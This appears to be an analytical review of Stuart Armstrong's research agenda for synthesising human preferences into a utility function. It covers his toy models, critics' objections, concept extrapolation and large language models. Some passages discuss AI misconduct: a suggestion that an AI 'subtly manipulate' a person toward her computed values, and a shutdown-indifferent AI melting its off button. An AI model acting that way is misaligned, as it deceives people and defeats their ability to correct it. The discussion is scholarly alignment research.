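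Adding also makes an outcome's score depend on how many comparisons it appears in. If the same person prefers B to D and B to E, B's score rises to 1 and ties with A, even though she prefers A to B. If she also preferred B to F, B would score higher than A.

Armstrong's replacement treats each weight as a statement about how far apart two outcomes should be, and chooses the utilities that fit all the statements best. For A, B and C, it minimises

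(U(A) − U(B) − 1)² + (U(B) − U(C) − 1)² + (U(A) − U(C) − 1)².

With only the first two terms, both gaps can be exactly 1, which makes the distance between A and C equal to 2. The third preference sets that distance at 1, so no utility function can satisfy all three exactly. This table compares some possible compromises.

| A above B | B above C | A above C | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
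| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 1/3 |

The last row is the best fit. The third preference now narrows the gap between A and C from 2 to 4/3, which makes sense because the person has said directly that she prefers A to C by only 1. D and E each end up 1 below B and no longer affect whether A beats B.

In the full method, a preference's weight also determines how much it matters to get that preference right. Armstrong thinks people who only slightly prefer one thing to another generally don't care much about the ordering. This is often true, but a parent might feel strongly that her older child should get slightly more pocket money, and only slightly more.

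A person's comparisons don't determine the relative utility of outcomes that no chain of comparisons connects. If the person had compared only A with C and B with D, the difference in utility between the two pairs could be anything. Armstrong gives both pairs the same average utility. When a commenter asked why, he replied that there was no information to distinguish them.

A commenter on the first toy model had already noticed the danger. Suppose someone says she prefers more social connection if everybody's basic needs are met, and a country with a good safety net if she lives in extreme poverty. These preferences concern separate sets of worlds, one good and one bad, and the method gives both sets the same average. Armstrong replied that one should add a third preference, for having all needs met over extreme poverty. That works here because she has such a preference and would state it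 if asked.

### A robot with gaps in its preferences

*Full toy model for preference learning*, from October 2019, puts most of the method together. A robot sorts "bleggs" (blue eggs) and "rubes" (red cubes) that arrive on a conveyor belt. It prefers a rube in the rube bin to one on the floor, and one on the floor to one in the blegg bin. It also prefers a rube on the floor to one on the belt, and dislikes seeing any object move further right along the belt, because objects that reach the end leave the room for good. Its preferences about bleggs are similar, but so much weaker that the preference for the floor over the belt vanishes.

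For bleggs, no preference now compares positions on the belt with other places, so the method gives the belt positions the same average as the other places, which is zero. If there are four positions and each step to the right lowers the score by 1, they score 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Armstrong says that common sense would never make any of them positive. The robot dislikes movement along the belt, but it has no preference for a blegg being at the start of the belt rather than on the floor.

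Usually this does no harm, because the robot can pick the blegg up later. But if time were running out and it couldn't reach a bin, it would rather leave a blegg at the start of the belt than on the floor. Giving two groups the same average still ranks individual members of one group above members of the other, and an AI will act on that ranking just as it acts on real preferences. One can't always ask for the missing preference, as with poverty, because this robot doesn't have one. The method also can't distinguish having no opinion from being sure that two things are equally good, because both have weight zero and so don't affect the fit.

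Armstrong's robot avoids the problem because it has a meta-preference that only preferences about the bins should matter. This reduces the weights of the belt preferences to zero, which removes all the odd values. The robot also has a meta-preference for treating bleggs and rubes alike, but it is too weak to make the two sets of preferences fully equal. Without the first meta-preference, the robot would have kept its liking for bleggs at the start of the belt.

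Then purple cubes and purple eggs arrive. The robot could ignore them, but it would need a sharp boundary between a slightly purple rube and a slightly reddish purple cube. It could treat a purple cube as partly a rube and give it a smaller reward. Or, since the room has four bins, it could use the two middle ones for purple objects. Armstrong says the choice depends on how machine learning extends the concepts, on the designers' defaults or on the robot's meta-preferences. He later worked on this problem under the name "concept extrapolation". The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) illustrates it by asking whether a novel combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog.

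A purple icosahedron, a nearly round solid with twenty flat faces, is even harder to classify. Its colour doesn't help, so the robot relies on its next strongest association, sharp edges, and treats the object as more like a rube. Armstrong notes that a robot with different associations might treat it as a blegg.

In the last scene, the belt brings objects that are nothing like bleggs or rubes. Some are alive, some float and some glow. The robot can press a button to stop them coming. If it cares only about the bins, it gains nothing by pressing, because it can ignore the objects. If it still cares about the belt, a strange object might count as a rube, and letting the object leave the room might be a loss. A cautious robot would then give up some utility to press the button, though never more than the largest penalty for ignoring the object.

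The robot's meta-preference about bins removed its belt preferences. This cleared away some meaningless numbers, but those preferences were also the robot's only reason to avoid the strange objects. This is a reason to add the avoidance rule separately, as Armstrong does in his third toy model, rather than rely on caution to emerge from the other preferences.

### When people reject the result

Unlike the robot, a person might see the utility function built for her. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he expects people to reject almost any set of values an AI presents as theirs, just because an AI produced it. He considers this a perfectly good meta-preference but has no way to include it. If someone wants her values to be anything except what the process produces, no output can satisfy her. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, he suggests that if people would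 object equally to every result, one might as well ignore the objection. If they object to some results more than others, the AI can at least try to reduce the objection.

The agenda also suggests letting the person take part in the construction, so that she is more willing to accept the outcome. If the utility function seems safe, it adds, people might want the AI to "subtly manipulate" her preferences towards it. One commenter asked why the AI shouldn't let her change the function instead, and warned that she would trust the AI less if she found out about the manipulation. The suggestion is also hard to reconcile with the one-step hypotheticals, which were meant to keep the AI from shaping the preferences it measures. She may also have a good reason to reject the function. If it contains something like the robot's preference for bleggs at the start of the belt, her objection may be the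 only sign that the method put it there.

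## Is building a utility function the right response to underdefined values?

The agenda's early critics, few of whom denied that human values have gaps, doubted that Armstrong's procedure would fill those gaps well. Some also doubted that a utility function was the right thing to fill them with.

### Questions that machine learning cannot settle

In a 2019 comment on the agenda, the cryptographer Wei Dai discussed the step where the AI generalises groups of preferences to every possible world. Armstrong had written that standard machine learning should already be able to do this. Dai values positive conscious experiences, but he has no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind having one. Machine learning usually needs labelled examples, and nobody knows how to label a computer running a rough copy of a brain. People approach such questions by doing philosophy. Dai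 thought that if we better understood how we do philosophy, we might be able to teach it to an AI.

Armstrong replied that the difficulty belongs to symbol grounding, the earlier step in which the AI works out what a person's concepts refer to. He agreed that machine learning could not yet do this. But moving the problem to an earlier step doesn't make it easier. In his agenda, he tests a proposed meaning by what it predicts. This is little use for a machine that behaves exactly as if it were happy, because people expect the same behaviour whether they think it is happy or think it feels nothing.

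The example is awkward for Armstrong because there may be a right answer about whether the machines feel anything. If a woman has no settled view about willing slaves, a synthesis can fill that gap either way without being mistaken about her. But if the machines feel nothing, a synthesis that counts them as happy could lead to a world full of them that gives her nothing she wanted.

Dai raised a broader version of this worry in a comment on another of Armstrong's posts. Suppose some moral theory is true, such as that only total happiness matters. A scheme that works from each person's own preferences might then devote only a small part of the universe's resources to what is really good, which Dai would count as a terrible outcome. Armstrong answered that the more he worked on the subject, the less coherent the idea of moral truth seemed to him. If strong evidence for such a truth turned up,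 he added, one could tell people about it, and that would affect their preferences. But telling people would help only if they responded to such evidence, and Dai's complaint was that many people's meta-preferences would lead them to other conclusions.

Dai also asked whether an AI would have to learn philosophy to respect the wishes of a philosopher who wants to work out his values by doing philosophy. Armstrong expected his method to produce something the philosopher would understand but find rather patchy. That result is adequate in Armstrong's sense, but it will disappoint a philosopher who thinks there is a right answer.

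### Is a utility function the right kind of object?

The ideal synthesis would involve millions of hypothetical preferences, so Armstrong expected a real AI to compute only a rough version, which he argued would still avoid the worst outcomes. For example, people can see that they don't want an AI to end all meaningful human contact just because contact is sometimes painful, so a very intelligent AI would see it too.

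A commenter found a gap in this argument. If designers write a separate synthesis procedure and give its output to the AI, the AI can't use its intelligence to improve that output. Armstrong replied that the AI would have a definition of the ideal synthesis and work out for itself what the definition implied. The commenter then asked how to give an AI that instruction, and why anyone should trust the ideal. Armstrong pointed to other parts of the agenda and said both questions needed more research.

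His explanation closes the gap but makes the definition more important, because an intelligent AI will work out everything the definition implies, including what follows from its mistakes. An AI using the method from the sorting-robot example would still give some bleggs a positive score for lying on the conveyor belt, no matter how cleverly it applied the method.

Another commenter agreed that some formal synthesis was necessary but wasn't convinced that it should produce a utility function. The commenter wanted a robot to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. Corrigibility is a property of how a robot makes decisions, whereas a utility function scores states of the world. Designers would have to translate one into the other, and each translation could introduce errors.

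Armstrong's later work suggests that alternatives to a utility function would run into similar trouble. In *Value generalisation theory of change* (Armstrong, 2026), he discusses methods for making an AI indifferent to being switched off. Such an AI won't try to stop anyone pressing the off button, but it might melt the button down to make a commemorative coin. To do better, it would have to understand what the button is for and apply that understanding in situations its designers never considered. So designers who aim for corrigibility still have to extend a concept that nobody has fully defined.

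In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) challenge the assumptions that preferences adequately represent human values and that being rational means maximising the satisfaction of one's preferences. Armstrong depends heavily on the first assumption, because his method has to turn each of a person's values into a comparison between situations or leave it out. He doesn't need the second, since he wants a utility function for its stability and doesn't think people have one.

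### Hand-built parts or a large model?

Charlie Steiner (2019), in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, compared the agenda to early work on image recognition. Researchers spent a long time designing features by hand, but finally succeeded with much larger models that used far more computing power and almost no hand-designed features. Steiner liked the agenda better than most proposals, but it still seemed to him like a list of parts that a human had designed. He was especially wary of meta-preferences. People often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them, so each extra step of such reasoning made him trust the AI less.

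Steiner didn't think a large model would learn human values just by learning to predict people. A model trained only to predict people will tend to describe them in finer detail than they describe themselves, and the level of detail matters in new situations. For example, someone who wants to be healthy might be happy to become a cyborg, but someone who wants her organs to stay in a particular state would not.

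A commenter replied that this was the ordinary problem of generalisation, which researchers would have to solve anyway before they could build very capable AI. The AI could list every reasonable way to extend what people had told it, construct cases where the extensions disagree, and ask people about those cases. Steiner answered that "generalise well" can mean at least three things:

- The AI predicts people's answers to new questions of the same kind as those it learned from.
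- It finds the right answers to a wider range of questions. For example, a program that has learned to write the numbers from 0 to 20 in binary might have to write 33, which needs more digits than any number it has seen.
- It gives better answers than its teachers, like a program that learns an Atari game from human players and then beats them.

Progress on the first does not necessarily bring progress on the others. The commenter thought asking people about disputed cases would lead from the second to the third. Steiner doubted this because people contradict themselves about unfamiliar situations and sometimes say foolish things to protect their self-image.

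The binary number and the game both have a standard of success, but a question about underdefined values may have none. In that case, the commenter's procedure would still narrow down the possible extensions of those values, but it wouldn't reveal one the person already had in mind.

Steiner had made a related point in a comment under the agenda. He argued that preferences belong to a model of a person, not to her atoms. Once designers have chosen a model and a procedure, there are no further "actual preferences" for the AI to check its result against. The task, in his view, is to model people as they want to be modelled. Steiner found this liberating, although he saw that it would be hard to explain to the public.

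### Preferences as strategies

In January 2020 Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI, objected that Armstrong was collecting the wrong preferences. He borrowed the blogger Sarah Constantin's image of a player who designs a game character and then plays it. The character is everything we consciously experience, including our opinions. The player is an unconscious learning process that gives us whatever opinions and feelings serve its purposes. Sotala argued that the Americans who answered the survey about reporters were expressing strategies, not values, and that the order of the questions changed which information went into choosing the strategy. In his view, even a meta-preference such as wanting to be more generous may be a strategy for winning admiration.

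One commenter replied that it is up to us which values to count, and that they, as a character, didn't much care what the player wanted. Sotala responded by imagining someone who wants the world to contain as much cheesecake as possible, because part of her brain has come to associate cheesecake with safety. An AI finds this preference and fills the world with cheesecake, but she feels no better.

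The agenda contains a possible answer to this example. If a man wants to date somebody because he wrongly thinks it would make him happy and respected, the synthesis keeps his wishes for happiness and respect and steers him away from the relationship. It could likewise treat cheesecake as a mistaken means to feeling safe. But Armstrong takes preferences from people's mental models, and the cheesecake lover's model doesn't include safety. The AI would have to find the connection some other way, perhaps by predicting how she would feel afterwards.

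Sotala didn't recommend satisfying the player instead. The player has no notion of human extinction, for example, and its values may be even less defined than the character's. He thought what we call human values might lie somewhere between the two, and admitted he was confused. If he is right, the synthesis may fail to satisfy people, but his account doesn't provide better-defined values to replace it.

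### From synthesis to concept extrapolation

From 2020 Armstrong concentrated on the concepts people use to express their goals. He used the term "model splintering" for cases where those concepts stop fitting the world, as "slavery" does when the slaves are willing. In 2021 and 2022 he worked on concept extrapolation, the attempt to extend such concepts to the situations they no longer fit. Some concepts have one obvious successor, as the older idea of energy did after relativity, while others have several. He told AXRP that "temperature" now has at least two: a quantity physicists define using energy and entropy, and the feeling of being hot or cold.

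The avoidance rule penalised situations where concepts broke down. Under the new approach, the AI lists the ways a concept could extend to new situations. Armstrong's team tested this with pictures of faces. In the training pictures, smiling people had the word "happy" written across them and unsmiling people had "sad". When the AI is later shown unsmiling faces marked "happy", it should keep both the faces and the words as candidates for what its goal concerned.

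Armstrong thinks coming up with the right candidate is harder than choosing it. If an AI has narrowed the candidates to videos of happy people and actual happy people, the harder part is done. A person could tell it which is right, or it could combine the candidates conservatively, for instance by adding their logarithms. Suppose a happy person takes a thousand times the resources of a video. An AI that maximized the number of people plus the number of videos would make only videos. An AI that maximized the sum of the logarithms would devote half its resources to each, however much each one takes. Filling half the universe with videos would be a great waste, but there would still be very many happy people.

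Averaging doesn't work when two candidates are opposites. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, imagined wanting a high bank balance until the Bitcoin blockchain, a record that keeps growing, reaches a certain length, and a low balance after that. Averaging this with the normal extrapolation would leave him with no preference about money. Armstrong replied that the AI should ignore sudden reversals unless there is evidence for them, since nothing else in human values behaves this way and people would say they didn't want their values to.

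That last reason is a meta-preference, so Armstrong has kept this part of the agenda. He also still denies that human values have a true essence and still accepts any of a family of adequate results. But he has dropped the agenda's list of one person's partial preferences at one time, with a weight for each. Concept extrapolation instead starts from examples of what people want and uses the AI's model of the world to suggest how the examples might extend.

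One of Armstrong's favourite examples of successful extrapolation is the path from the declaration that "all men are created equal" to votes for women. Few people today would object to that extension, but we judge it by values that it helped to form. Armstrong recognises that whether a concept has extended well is a value judgement, and that the values behind that judgement have to be extended too.

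He later returned to CoinRun, the game in which agents ran past a coin that researchers had moved. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report that their agent, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), solves this problem. They describe the agent's goal as underdefined, but only the training left it open, since the designers always wanted the coin. ACE shows that an agent can correctly extend a goal that its designers have already settled, which is a different task from extending one that people have left open themselves.

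### What large language models change

Steiner's objection has become much stronger since 2019. Large language models learned how people use words like "home" and "slavery" without anyone listing the connotations. According to *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026), people can now convey to a computer what their words mean and what they prefer, which was impossible ten years ago. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that because models acquire human-like concepts so early in training, those concepts are more likely to shape their motivations. An Anthropic researcher goes further in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, and would find it a close call whether to prefer the values that the company's model Claude 3 Opus would reach after ideal reflection or those a median human would reach.

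The objection to a separate synthesis procedure has also become stronger. If a model already understands that people don't want to be lonely, it seems wasteful to give it a utility function computed without that understanding.

Dai's objection still stands, because the text that models learn from contains every side of the argument about which physical systems are conscious, but no agreed answer. Sotala's does too, because people mostly write down what they consciously think. A model that learned from everything the cheesecake lover had written might well infer that she wanted cheesecake.

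Armstrong thinks language models still lack important parts of how people handle new situations. In *Value generalisation 2* (Armstrong, 2026), he says that people notice when a situation is new in a way that matters, pick out the relevant concepts, and then weigh them. He thinks models are good only at the weighing. His example draws on the story that Plato defined man as a featherless biped and Diogenes replied by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong told Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a version in which Diogenes grips a small pale fellow by the neck and argues that he is too stupid to be human. The model answered that the fellow was clearly human. It pointed out the resemblance to the old story and recommended using a chicken, but missed the possibility that the fellow was one.

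This is only one informal trial, and Armstrong says that people who heard the same description would probably have given the same answer. As a commenter pointed out, Diogenes's audience could see the bird, while the model had only a few words describing it. Still, the trial shows how much a verdict depends on the description, which was also true of people in the survey about reporters.

Standard tests may not settle the question either. In an old story, a program trained to detect tanks from photographs taken on cloudy days learns to detect dark skies instead. Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change: putting it into practice*, says that ACE learned to separate the tanks from the darkness in a test of this kind. But he adds that an ordinary image model could probably pass too if it had seen enough tanks and forests, because the test would no longer be unfamiliar.

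Armstrong says his research programme doesn't depend on models being bad at generalising. He considers the work more urgent if they become good at it, because an AI can know what people would want without making that its goal. He also expects values to be harder to extend than facts. Scientists dropped the idea of a vital force when they no longer needed it, but an AI that is supposed to prevent suffering can't drop the idea of suffering.

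*Value generalisation theory of change* argues that an AI loyal only to people's present values might manipulate them in ways those values don't condemn, because people have no criteria yet for what will count as pressure or trickery in some future situations. Armstrong's 2019 agenda aimed to capture a person's values at a particular time, so it would face this danger wherever it extended the concept of "manipulation" wrongly.

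It is also unclear whether an AI should do what a person would do. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) start from studies showing that people sometimes judge humans and AI systems differently, and extend the comparison to the systems' designers. An AI that applied moral concepts exactly as a person does might therefore act in ways that people would condemn in an AI.

### Choices without a best answer

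Some choices stay open even when a person knows the options well and no rewording would sway her. Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026) gives the example of choosing between becoming a commercial lawyer and a philosopher. Chang, an Oxford philosopher, calls such options "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good.

If the two careers were exactly equal, an extra £500 a year would make law the better choice, but many people still wouldn't consider it better. No single utility function can represent this, because if it gives two options the same score, any improvement to one breaks the tie, and if it gives them different scores, one is already better.

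According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang criticises designers who give each criterion a weight and adjust the weights until the results look acceptable. She thinks this ignores hard choices. Armstrong's synthesis also relies on weights, so the criticism applies to it. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes Chang's government-funded project to design AI that handles such choices differently. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang welcomes help from machines with decisions as large as careers, taxes and war, but she wants people to stay involved, as her title indicates.

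One alternative is to keep several utility functions and call an option better only when all of them rank it higher. Suppose one function gives law 10 and philosophy 8, and another gives law 8 and philosophy 10. If the extra £500 adds 0.1 to law in both, the first still ranks law higher and the second still ranks philosophy higher, as they should. Armstrong's later method is partly similar, since the AI keeps several candidates before combining them.

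Armstrong's argument from stability counts against leaving the matter open. Someone who has the law job with the extra £500 might swap it for philosophy, since philosophy is no worse, and then swap philosophy for the law job without the £500, giving up £500 a year for nothing. She can avoid this by remembering what she gave up and refusing the second swap, but then her choice depends on her history as well as her current options. Armstrong would rather settle her preferences in advance, and if both careers are acceptable to her, an arbitrary ranking does little harm.

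The ranking does more damage if it hides that she had a choice. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that an AI that optimises for several objectives at once can't recognise when its options are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them. It therefore can't tell when to hand a decision back. An AI with a single utility function might put law ahead by a tiny margin and recommend it, and she would never learn that she could just as reasonably have become a philosopher.
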